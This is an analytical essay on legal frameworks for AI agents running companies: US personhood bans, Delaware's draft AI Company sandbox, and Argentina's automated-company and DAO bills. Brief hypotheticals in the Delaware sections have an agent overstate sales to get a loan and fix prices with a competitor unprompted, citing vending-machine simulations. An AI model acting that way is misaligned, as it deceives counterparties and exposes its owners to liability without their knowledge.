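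Claggett also gives a religious reason: humans alone are made in God's image. On this view, a machine that imitates a person is still a machine, just as a donkey that could speak would still be a donkey. Tennessee's Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, also wanted to separate AI from "God-created life", according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Somebody who accepts this reasoning can support the ban on personhood without evidence about whether AI is conscious. But the reasoning explains that ban better than it explains the rules on company posts, since the law has never treated a directorship as a sign of human dignity.

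Other reasons given for the bills fit them poorly. The Tennessee sponsors mentioned AI chief executives, chatbots running for office, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. Their law changes the meaning of one word, so it would affect an AI chief executive only where some other statute requires a person in the post, and it does nothing to make companions safer. In KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), Moon described trying an AI companion called Pi and complained that "It never told me that I was wrong." That is a good reason to worry about flattering chatbots, but barring them from owning land would not address the problem.

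Business groups objected mainly to the cost. According to Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026), Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce told the hearing on Moon's bill that its language was unclear and that it would discourage investment. He also feared an expensive conflict with President Trump's executive order favouring light regulation of AI, but Moon maintained that the bill was compatible with the order. The Chamber's complaint about clarity is fair, because the bill's duties of oversight are vague. The ban on personhood alone would cost businesses almost nothing, because they cannot now use AI systems as legal persons.

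### Whether a ban is premature

An essay in AI Frontiers objects that legislators are closing off an option before anyone knows whether they will need it. The essay does not advocate personhood for today's language models. It argues that a more advanced agent might cause harm for which no particular human is at fault, and that the law could then influence the agent directly if the agent had money or computing power to lose. It also argues that AI consciousness is an open scientific question that a legislature cannot settle by declaration.

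Ohio's bill partly answers the first point because it would make owners responsible for all harm, giving victims somebody to sue even when no human was careless. It wouldn't help victims of agents with no traceable owner, and personhood would help them only if a court could reach the agents' assets. The objection about consciousness is stronger. The bills could bar AI from office and property without saying whether it is conscious, so the declaration adds a risk of error for little practical benefit.

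The essay also warns that these laws may be hard to undo. This is less worrying given its finding that they have little immediate impact and mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood. Judges have shown little sign of wanting to extend personhood. The Utah Attorney General's Office knew of no American court that had granted it even to an animal, although Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, notes that two judges on New York's highest court dissented in favour of an elephant named Happy. A legislature could repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, which would be easier than withdrawing personhood from agents that already had employees and creditors.

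AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans instead, for example on AI voting, marriage between AI systems and humans, or AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. The first two would not affect the bicycle company, but a ban on access to bank accounts could stop its agent from paying a supplier, a payment that even Ohio's much longer bill would allow.

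## The case for a supervised company form: Delaware's draft law

Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI system as a company's manager. By contrast, a draft law in Delaware would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent must manage. At first, AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox run by state officials.

### From resolution to draft

Work on the sandbox began in July 2025, when Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution that had bipartisan support. According to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the state's AI Commission had until January 2026 to draft legislation. GovTech reports that the Commission wanted to start with corporate governance.

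In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site. The 36-page draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June, and its principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. Some lawyers were unimpressed, and one blog post, *Alternative Entities* (2026), suggested that people might look back on the proposal as the moment the AI craze "jumped the shark".

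### The argument for a legal identity

John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, made the main public case for the AIC in July 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents can already do business with today's technology.
2. A ban would probably fail, and would push the activity abroad or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.
3. An agent with a recognised legal identity is easier to hold to account, because people know whom to sue and there is money to pay them.
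4. A state should therefore create such an identity, test it under supervision and keep the power to shut a company down.

Even if bans fail, a new legal identity may add little, because most agents already have somebody behind them whom a victim can sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the sandbox, told a June meeting that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. He also mentioned that Morgan Stanley already gives agents access to stock-trading platforms. But an agent that trades through a customer's account presumably trades for that customer, who owes the money.

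Callahan's complaint fits ownerless agents better, but they could not become AICs, because somebody has to apply, put money in and serve as the company's owner. For an agent with an owner, the new form could leave a victim with less to claim. A creditor could pursue the woman's savings if she ran the bicycle business in her own name, but normally not if she ran it through an AIC.

The better argument for the AIC is that it would have to hold a minimum amount of capital, keep a log of what its agent does and disclose that software is in charge. An ordinary Delaware LLC can follow an agent's decisions without doing any of these. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also point out that people at first objected to the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation but later adopted them widely. This shows that an unfamiliar company form can become ordinary, but humans managed those companies, and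 the comparison leaves out any new forms that failed.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also regard democratically made law as the ultimate source of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. The AIC would help with alignment only if agents change their behaviour in response to legal rules. A trial could collect evidence on whether they do.

### What the sponsors stand to gain

Both writers have an interest in the outcome. They disclose in their article that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue.

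The trial would earn Delaware very little. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so a thousand of them would raise $1 million, or about 0.05% of what the state already collects from companies. Delaware would gain much more if AICs became permanent and popular. Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move them into ordinary law if the trial goes well.

Under the draft, the Secretary of State would also set the minimum capital, chair the committee that admits companies and appoint two of its ten voting members. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice would have votes too, so the Secretary could not decide alone. Still, the Secretary, who promotes the new form for its revenue, would have a large part in judging whether the trial worked.

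### How the trial would work

Suppose the woman wants her agent to run an AIC. She cannot apply in her own name, because applicants must be entities organised under Delaware law and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. She therefore applies through her company, Spoke LLC.

Spoke LLC has to describe the business, the risks to the public, the plan for the test and how it would wind the test down. It also lists the Delaware rules it wants to be exempt from. The agency in charge of a rule can refuse the exemption, and nobody can get an exemption from criminal or consumer-protection law. Delaware cannot waive federal law either, so a human would still have to be the responsible party for the AIC's tax number. The committee has 30 days to decide but can extend the deadline.

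If the committee approves, Spoke LLC forms the AIC and becomes its only member, meaning its owner. A test may last up to 24 months, but the whole programme ends after 30 months, so a company that joined in the tenth month would have at most 20 left.

Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose:

- Spoke LLC's name, contact details and registration number
- the protection from liability that Spoke LLC and the AIC have
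- the date when the test will end, and the possibility that it will end sooner
- where to complain, and that disputes go to Delaware's Court of Chancery
- that Delaware does not endorse the business.

A lender would look closely at when the trial ends, because a five-year loan would outlast it. Spoke LLC's application must therefore explain how the company would meet obligations that continue after that, but the lender might still ask for a guarantee.

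Spoke LLC would have to swear in advance that it is technically able to terminate the agent. The Secretary of State could suspend the test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that Spoke LLC was breaking the law or about to. Spoke LLC could appeal a suspension to the committee, but the draft does not allow a further appeal to a court.

### An AI agent as manager

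The draft makes the AI agent the AIC's manager and calls it "an agent of the AIC", meaning a legal representative. This departs from the *Restatement*'s view that programs are tools. The draft treats the software as a "person" only in its role as manager. The AIC, not the agent, owns the bicycles and owes the debts. The AIC can carry on any lawful business except banking.

The agent must make a signed record of every action it takes. Spoke LLC must keep the business's records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox. Some victims can bring claims against a dissolved AIC up to three years after it publishes a notice of its dissolution, so the records could be gone by the time they need them.

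The draft also contains two unusual presumptions. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its design and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible human would have foreseen. If the agent overstated the shop's sales to obtain $50,000, the lender would not have to search the agent's reasoning for proof of intent. This would ease the evidentiary problem that Hoel and Aguirre expect, although the AIC could presumably try to rebut the presumption.

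The presumption about knowledge could be very broad. If the agent's training data included a recall notice for a type of brake, a court might presume that the AIC knew the brakes were dangerous. But neither presumption applies to Spoke LLC. The presumptions make it easier to win a case against the AIC but do little to help a victim reach the owner behind it.

The law would also treat outsiders as knowing everything in the AIC's filings, including its statement of purpose, and the AIC would have power to act only within that purpose. If the agent ordered motorcycles for a company whose stated purpose was refurbishing bicycles, the AIC might argue that it did not have to pay. Most modern companies avoid such disputes because their founding papers allow any lawful business.

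### What the draft still reserves for humans

The draft reserves only a few roles for humans. The most important is the member representative, an individual whom the owner appoints to act on its behalf and who receives legal papers served on the AIC. An individual must also be the contact for the sandbox application. The AIC's registered agent must keep a human at its office, as large registered agents must today, and cannot operate only through a virtual office.

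The member, which need not be human, has several other powers. Only the member may sue in the AIC's name, although Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the measure could let agents file lawsuits. The member signs the AIC's filings and can dissolve the company. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must choose another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

During the trial, though, every member would be an entity such as Spoke LLC, whose operating agreement could require it to follow software's instructions. The member representative might then be the only human closely involved. The draft does not require that person to own Spoke LLC, understand the agent or approve its actions, so a nominee could probably do the job. Anyone who accepts the post submits to the jurisdiction of the Delaware courts but does not become liable for the AIC's debts.

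The draft is stricter on ownership than existing LLC law. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this, so Bayern's plan would fail. The draft also makes copying harder. An AIC cannot own another AIC, each new business idea needs a separate application, and every AIC must have its own minimum capital. An agent could leave its debts behind much more easily with an ordinary LLC, and the draft would not stop it from using one.

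The case for the trial is weaker because the AIC form is voluntary. It would mostly attract owners who were willing to accept supervision. Even if their companies behaved well, that would be little evidence of how an agent behaves when its owner wants to avoid attention.

### A company that cannot hire

As an AIC, the bicycle company might not be able to hire its two mechanics or even sell a bicycle to an ordinary customer. Participants may test their business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC, and an individual is not an entity.

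The company is testing an AI agent's ability to conduct business, which includes hiring, so it would be hard to argue that employees only help to run the test and are not its subjects. The argument would be even harder to make about customers, because selling bicycles is the service the company offers.

The restriction may be a drafting mistake. Elsewhere, the draft describes innovations that benefit "the public at large" and includes instructions for counterparties on where to report consumer-protection problems, which would be odd if no consumer could take part. Or the restriction may be deliberate, since businesses can usually protect themselves better than individuals can. If so, the trial would provide no direct evidence on some of the most disputed questions, such as how an agent treats its staff.

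The AIC could get around the restriction by obtaining the mechanics' work through a conventional company. It could pay a staffing firm, or Spoke LLC could employ the mechanics itself. A mechanic could also form a one-person LLC, which would count as an entity. The AIC could also sell its bicycles to shops.

Borrowing is easier, because a bank is an entity. The bank must identify the human in control, and the member representative might count as that human, depending on how much authority Spoke LLC had given them.

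### How much money an AIC must hold

To be "adequately capitalized", an AIC must be able to continue in business and pay its debts when they fall due, and it must have enough capital for the kind of business it does. It must also pass two numerical tests based on a minimum that the Secretary of State sets:

- Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum.
- Its cash, including very safe short-term investments, must at least equal the minimum.

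The draft does not give a figure for the minimum, so this example uses $100,000. The AIC owes $300,000 and has assets of $450,000, of which $120,000 is cash. Its assets must exceed $400,000, and it passes both tests. It then loses $80,000 in cash on a bad purchase.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After Spoke LLC adds $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (must be at least $100,000) | $120,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
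| Total assets (must exceed $400,000) | $450,000 | $370,000 | $430,000 |
| Result | Passes both tests | Fails both tests | Passes both tests |

The shortfall in assets is just over $30,000, but the shortfall in cash is $60,000. Spoke LLC must therefore add $60,000 to satisfy both tests. If it does not pay, the AIC's creditors can enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf. This benefits the lender, because an ordinary LLC's owner normally has no duty to put in more money after a loss.

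Spoke LLC could not solve the problem by lending the AIC $60,000. The loan would raise the AIC's cash to $100,000 but also raise its debts to $360,000. The AIC would then need assets of more than $460,000 and would have only $430,000. Spoke LLC could reduce the payment by having the AIC sell $30,000 of bicycles at their book value. The sale would turn inventory into cash without changing total assets, and Spoke LLC would then need to add only slightly more than $30,000.

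Lawsuits make the calculation less certain because liabilities include contingent debts, which may or may not arise. If an injured rider sues for $200,000, the AIC might count all or part of that amount, depending on its chances in court. The draft does not specify which is right. The AIC is not allowed to pay its owner any profits if the payment would leave it short of capital.

### When the owner has to pay

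Zeberkiewicz describes protection from liability as the incentive to join the sandbox. A victim can sometimes hold an LLC's owner liable by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's representative. The draft blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act.

The timing of a sale therefore matters. Suppose the AIC loses the $80,000 on Monday, sells a batch of bicycles with faulty brakes on Tuesday and receives the $60,000 on Friday. Someone hurt by the brakes could use those arguments against Spoke LLC because the AIC was short of capital on Tuesday, but would still have to prove that the AIC was an instrument or representative. If the AIC had sold the bicycles the week before, the victim could not use either argument.

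Adequate capital does not protect an owner in every case. Spoke LLC would be liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft's definition of "willful" covers someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. Spoke LLC would also be liable if it allowed the AIC to do business outside its stated purpose and knew, or should have known, about it. Anyone can still be liable for their own conduct, so the woman might have to pay if she had set up the agent carelessly.

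The shield is hardest to justify when an agent breaks the law without being asked. Suppose the bicycle agent agreed on prices with a competitor, as models have done in vending machine simulations, and Spoke LLC received the profits without knowing where they came from. The AIC would be liable, but Spoke LLC probably did not "use" it to fix prices. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield appeared too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

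The duty to add capital might make the liability shield much weaker than it looks. If the AIC had $450,000 in assets and already owed $300,000 when a court ordered it to pay $2 million, it would need more than $2.4 million in assets to pass the first test. Read literally, the draft would require Spoke LLC to add more than $1.95 million, and the victim could enforce that duty as a creditor. But the draft also provides that a member is not liable for an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member.

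A court would have to reconcile these provisions. The drafters surely did not intend to make owners pay without limit, because that would defeat the purpose of the liability shield. But they did not cap the duty or explain whether Spoke LLC could escape it by dissolving the AIC as soon as a large claim arose.

Even under an unlimited duty, Spoke LLC could pay no more than its own property is worth. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to stay that way. If Spoke LLC later ran out of money, its limited liability would normally protect the woman from having to pay its debts. Requiring insurance would help victims more, but the draft only allows an AIC to buy liability insurance.

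### Secret records and a letter from Congress

Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The public could not see anything an applicant gave the sandbox officials, including its reports on the test, but the officials could share these records with other regulators, auditors and grand juries. The public could look up an AIC's certificate, which names its member and describes its purpose. It would not show how much capital the company had.

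The exemption covers much more than the trade secrets that businesses reasonably want to keep from competitors. It also covers complaints, so a wholesaler could not use a records request to find out that three other wholesalers had complained about the same AIC. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the committee had been too lenient, and the courts could not review its decisions under Delaware's usual administrative procedures.

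Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez answer that the trial would give legislators a full record on which to base a permanent law, but the Act could expire before that record was complete. The committee's final report would be due six months after the last test ended, and interim reports would be optional. If the programme started six months after enactment, the latest date the draft allows, the last test could end in month 36, the same month the Act would expire. The final report might then not appear until month 42.

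On 26 October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the proposal, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. A press release carried by Targeted News Service announced an investigation into the "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI.

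Comer also argued that the AIC would help human owners escape responsibility when their AI acts recklessly, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an automated French summary of an Ars Technica report. He feared that hidden interests behind state AI initiatives were trying to shape regulation to keep out competitors. One interested company, Norm Ai, is openly involved, though even open involvement can give a company too much influence over the rules.

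TechSpot reports that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter. The draft's supporters had already partly answered it in July by stressing that criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply and that officials could suspend an AIC. This answers the fear that nobody would supervise the agents. Comer's objection about liability remains serious, however, because the draft's supporters have not settled who pays when a properly funded AIC causes more harm than it can pay for.

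Nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly by 19 November 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber, or 25 in the House and 13 in the Senate.

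## Argentina's bill for automated companies

Argentina's government wants to add AI-managed companies to the country's general company law, with no trial period and no committee to decide who may take part. Delaware, by contrast, would test them for a limited time.

### What Milei announced

Milei set out the plan in his Financial Times article of 3 June 2026, "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself". RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) reports that he proposed "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots, and hoped that Buenos Aires would do for AI what Amsterdam did for shipping. Stevens's *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?* (2026) quotes the article's statement that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* adds that the plan included unregulated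 AI and low taxes, and that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, contributed to the article.

According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, current Argentine law has no concept of a company without persons, and those persons must be either humans or legal persons that humans represent.

The government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May, and Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported on 1 June that it had entered the Senate. The bill would replace Law 19.550, which has governed Argentine companies since 1972. The Justice Ministry's draft of 28 May, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), has 277 articles, most of them about ordinary matters such as mergers and shareholder meetings. One article deals with automated companies and eight with organisations that run on a blockchain.

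### The automated company

Under Article 14, a company of any legal type is a *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, if it does business through "autonomous algorithmic systems or artificial intelligence agents" and needs no employees or other "human resources for its ordinary operation". It must declare this in its founding document and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause.

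Article 14 contains nothing else, so the ordinary rules on owners and managers still apply. Article 1 requires one or more persons who commit themselves to contribute to the company. Article 10 recognises only human beings and legal persons as owners, and an AI agent is neither. Human shareholders are optional only in that another company can own the shares, which Delaware and the United Kingdom already allow. The law firm Marval notes in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* that a company with a single owner could itself own another such company, so there might be several companies between a company and its nearest human owner.

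The draft is stricter about management. Article 88 puts one or more human or legal persons in charge and makes the post "personal and non-delegable". If a company holds the post, Article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently and makes the company jointly liable for that human's actions. Every automated company would therefore have a human manager, although Milei's article suggested otherwise.

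How much that human must do is less certain. Managers owe the company loyalty and the diligence of a good businessperson. But Article 256 allows the founders of a simplified company, a form meant for quick and cheap registration, to "limit, waive or increase" certain managers' duties to the company. The article doesn't specify which ones. A founder could use this form for an automated company and try to excuse its manager from monitoring the software.

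In Argentina, the woman with the bicycle business could register a simplified company within 24 hours, make herself its owner and manager, and leave the work to her AI agent. The company would not qualify as automated while it employed two mechanics. If she sent the repairs to another workshop, it might qualify, unless a court counted the workshop's staff as "human resources". Article 14 does not cover what happens when an automated company later hires somebody.

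She would also have little reason to want the label, because Article 14 attaches no tax break or exemption to it. In practice, the label would mainly show customers and lenders, through the company's name, that software does the work.

Milei's description of the plan goes much further than the draft bill, which gives legal personhood to companies, as present law does, but not to AI agents. In his reply to Harari, quoted by the Buenos Aires Herald, he wrote that "giving legal personhood to AI agents" would not bring on the Judgment Day of the *Terminator* films. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objected that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), but his objection applies more to Milei's wording than to the bill.

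### Organisations that run on a blockchain

The most autonomous form in the draft is the DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". Its members usually hold digital tokens instead of shares, and its rules, which the draft calls the protocol, run as a program on a blockchain. For example, a protocol could pay a supplier as soon as a delivery is confirmed, without a vote. Under Article 258, a DAO may be wholly or partly autonomous.

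The Next Web, relying on legal analyses, reports that even a DAO would need two humans, a legal representative and a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Article 260 of the draft supports the first claim. It requires one or more humans (*personas humanas*) to represent the DAO and bind it in "all acts that require human intervention". The articles on DAOs do not list those acts. Presumably they would be determined by other laws, and by banks and landlords that insist on a human signature, and the protocol could do everything else alone.

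The claim about the promoter is only partly right. Article 261 defines the promoter as the *persona* who signs the founding document and takes charge of the formation. It does not add *humana*, as Article 260 does, so a company could apparently be the promoter. The unlimited liability covers only debts that the promoter takes on to form and register the DAO, such as a lawyer's bill, and it ends once the DAO is registered and takes over those debts. Critics fear that the promoter's liability may be worth little once the DAO makes decisions that nobody fully understands, but under Article 262 the promoter would already have been released by then.

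The DAO comes closest to Milei's company without human shareholders. Its founding document has to name only the legal representative and the promoter, who need not be a member, whereas an ordinary company's must name its owners. It is unclear whether a DAO could have no members, because the general requirement of at least one person applies to DAOs only where it is compatible with their form.

If a DAO has members, the draft requires its protocol to let only identified people or companies acquire tokens, and to keep each token linked to its holder's identity. The registry can cancel the DAO's registration if the protocol does not meet these requirements. A DAO may register before its protocol is running, but it then has six months to get the identity checks working.

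### When the company's money runs out

Suppose an automated company's delivery robot causes a $200,000 injury and the company has $30,000. Its only owner promised to contribute $10,000 and has paid $4,000. The victim can collect the $30,000 and probably the $6,000 the owner still owes. Article 18 protects the owner from paying more, even when the company owes wages or taxes.

That leaves $164,000. A court could make the owner pay if somebody had used the company to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove intent to defraud, but under Article 3 courts must use this power sparingly. The victim might also sue the human manager for breaching the duty of diligence, perhaps by ignoring reports that the robot had hit people before. If neither claim succeeds, the victim bears the loss.

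Someone harmed by a DAO would have an even weaker claim against the human involved. The legal representative is liable only for harm caused by intentional wrongdoing, abuse of the post, or a violation of the law, the founding document or the DAO's instructions. Ordinary carelessness is not included, so a representative who signs whatever the protocol produces would be fairly safe, provided that the documents were lawful. Neither Article 14 nor the DAO articles require insurance or the minimum capital that Delaware would require of an AIC.

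Article 20 of the draft prohibits people from lending their names as owners, and Article 21 makes those who do so liable without limit. A person who held shares on behalf of an AI agent would therefore risk unlimited liability. Neither article covers nominee managers or a DAO's legal representative.

### The Senate hearings

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. His main argument about automated companies was that there is "no reason to think" they will be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). If he is right, the law needs few special rules for them, and Article 14 has few. But no country has tried such companies on a large scale, so there is little reason to be confident that they are safe. Article 14 would not help anyone find out whether they are, because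 it does not require automated companies to log what their agents do.

Paula Taddei Farfán, a government legal official, told the same hearing that the state would stop assuming it knows better than private individuals how to organise their businesses. Opponents raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, and asked for ways to trace what automated companies do. Muñoz (2026) writes in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the meeting ended without a committee report, which the bill normally needs before the full Senate votes on it.

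The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived it (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). The most prominent critic that day was Ricardo Nissen, the former head of the companies registry in Buenos Aires. La Prensa's *Senado* (2026) reports that Nissen agreed the 1972 law needs changing but thought this bill would establish the company "as a trap", making the rich richer while workers gained nothing. He complained of people who manipulate company law and escape all consequences.

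Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, attacked Nissen's record. As head of the registry, he had refused to apply an earlier law on simplified companies because he considered them a tool for money laundering and tax evasion. Her criticism may be fair, but it does not address his objection to the bill.

Nissen's money-laundering objection is stronger against simplified companies than against DAOs. The registry would have 24 hours to check a simplified company's formal requirements and register it, and Article 2 forbids registries from adding their own conditions. DAOs would have to identify their token holders, although officials would need a court order to inspect any part of a protocol that is a trade secret. *El Senado de remate* (2026), by the environmental foundation FARN and other civil-society groups, argues more broadly that the reform would obscure who really owns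 a company.

The objection about jobs is weaker. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) lists the automated company, which would have no employees, among the bill's most contested features. But a business can already replace its staff with software, and it would get no reward under Article 14 for doing so. Article 18 is a greater risk to workers, because a mechanic whose employer went bankrupt could not normally claim unpaid wages from the employer's owners.

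La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported on 19 August that much of the argument at the next hearing was about matters other than automated companies. Two company-law specialists, Carlos Molina Sandoval and Diego Duprat, praised the bill's flexibility and its methods for settling disputes between shareholders. Another lawyer, Eduardo Favier Dubois, wanted the Senate to reject the bill and update the existing law instead. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja objected that the bill would take over powers the constitution reserves to the provinces, which run their own registries. The Senado de Corrientes, a provincial senate, likewise asked the province's national senators to seek changes to several articles on registration. Objections like these could delay or defeat the bill even if nobody opposed automated companies.

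As of 19 August 2026, the bill was in committee, and the committee's chair, Nadia Márquez, had called another session for the following week to finish hearing experts. The bill still needed a committee report and approval by both chambers. If it passes, it will take effect 180 days after publication.

### A rival bill on human responsibility

Marcela Pagano, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, has proposed a different reform, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. Pagano agrees that company law is out of date, but would amend the 1972 law rather than replace it. Her slogan is "Argentina in 24 hours, but without ghost companies". Her bill would also allow automated companies and DAOs with limited liability, provided that every company has at least one responsible and identifiable human domiciled in Argentina.

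An automated company would have to keep a human in a permanent compliance post. That person would answer for the lawful operation of the software and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, limited liability would not apply to debts that arose while it was empty, and any managers and owners who had tolerated the vacancy would have to pay those debts themselves.

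Suppose the compliance officer resigns on 1 March, the agent borrows $50,000 on 10 March and nobody has filled the post by April. Read literally, the bill would make the owner liable for the loan, even though the agent took it out within 30 days of the resignation. If the owner had appointed someone on 20 March, the owner would have kept limited liability. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to fill the post quickly, but not necessarily to choose someone competent.

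| | Government bill | Pagano's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may own an automated company | Humans or legal persons | The same, but the company must identify the humans who ultimately control it or own more than 10% |
| Who manages it | A human, or a company that appoints one | As under the 1972 law |
| Extra human for an automated company | None | A compliance officer domiciled in Argentina |
| Human for a DAO | A legal representative | A contact domiciled in Argentina |
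| Logs of automated decisions | Not required by Article 14 | Required for important decisions |
| Insurance | Not required by Article 14 | Required above a level of size or risk that regulations would set |

Both bills require a human to hold a position, but neither requires a human to approve particular loans or contracts. They differ most on what happens when that human is missing or unknown. If a DAO operated anonymously, for example, the Pagano bill would impose unlimited liability on the people who governed its protocol in practice or benefited from it, though courts would still have to find them.

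Her bill is vague about how the compliance officer would "answer for" taxes, wages and consumer claims. If the officer must pay them when the company cannot, few people with savings will accept the post. If the officer only has to make sure that the company complies, an injured customer may get nothing from the officer unless the officer was at fault. The list also leaves out ordinary commercial debts, so the officer would be little help to the lender of the $50,000. The insurance requirement could matter more than the compliance officer to the person hit by the delivery robot, but Pagano would exempt smaller businesses, which are the least likely to have $200,000.

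## The case against human-only rules: their cost and the alternatives

Under Pagano's bill, an automated company would have to keep a compliance officer even if its software never broke a rule. Some critics of human-only rules object mainly to costs like this. Others think that lawmakers have better ways to control AI agents, or that agents would be less dangerous if they had legal rights.

### Cost and protectionism

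American law already reserves much work for people. About a fifth of all jobs require formal certification, according to Rinehart, and legislators keep adding requirements. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts. Seven states have recently passed laws that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement. Licences can also keep out new methods. A federal court upheld a North Carolina restriction that treats drone operators' maps and models as unlicensed surveying.

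Rinehart was responding to Mark Zuckerberg, who had imagined a world where everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. A human lawyer would still have to file motions in that world, so Rinehart expects the law, as well as the software's abilities, to determine how much AI changes the economy.

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that where machines do better, the law should sometimes require automation and even forbid humans to intervene. She mainly objects that lawmakers look at AI's failures without checking how often people fail at the same job. She would compare people and machines on their results, how many people they can serve, how well they can explain a decision, how easily others can trace a failure, how fast they improve, and who is liable. For example, Amazon's recruiting tool learned its bias from the company's own hiring data, so its human recruiters may have been no fairer.

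Lobel also wants to keep arguments about safety separate from arguments about jobs. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Its supporters called it a safety measure and a protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. If a human override makes a truck less safe, as Lobel thinks it could, the state would do better to help drivers retrain than to put them in the cab. But Lobel's own test requires evidence about both drivers and software. She cites a federal estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which doesn't measure how often the software fails.

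Her best example is aviation. Planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. A pilot must still be on board, so the law can bar humans from doing a task while requiring a human in the job.

The cost of a human-only rule therefore depends on what it requires. If the bicycle agent makes 40 decisions a day and a human needs three minutes to check each one, approval takes two hours of paid work daily. Requiring a human director costs much less, unless directors want high pay for the risk of liability. The objection about cost is strongest against rules that require humans to perform or approve acts, the same rules that the argument about gradual disempowerment supports.

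A New York bill, S7263, shows how human-only rules can spread. It would make operators liable for damages when their chatbots give responses that would be a crime of unlicensed practice if a human gave them. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, says that people could still ask general questions and that the bill targets chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, some of which have given users false medical licence numbers.

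Artificial Lawyer's *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* points out that the bill also covers "information" and "advice". On a broad reading, a sales team could no longer get a confidentiality agreement from its company's AI tool without involving a lawyer. The woman in the bicycle case might not be able to ask a chatbot whether to form an LLC or a corporation. The bill had reached its third reading by March 2026. Its wording supports the charge of protectionism more than its stated purpose does, because a ban on false licence numbers would take no legitimate business away from software.

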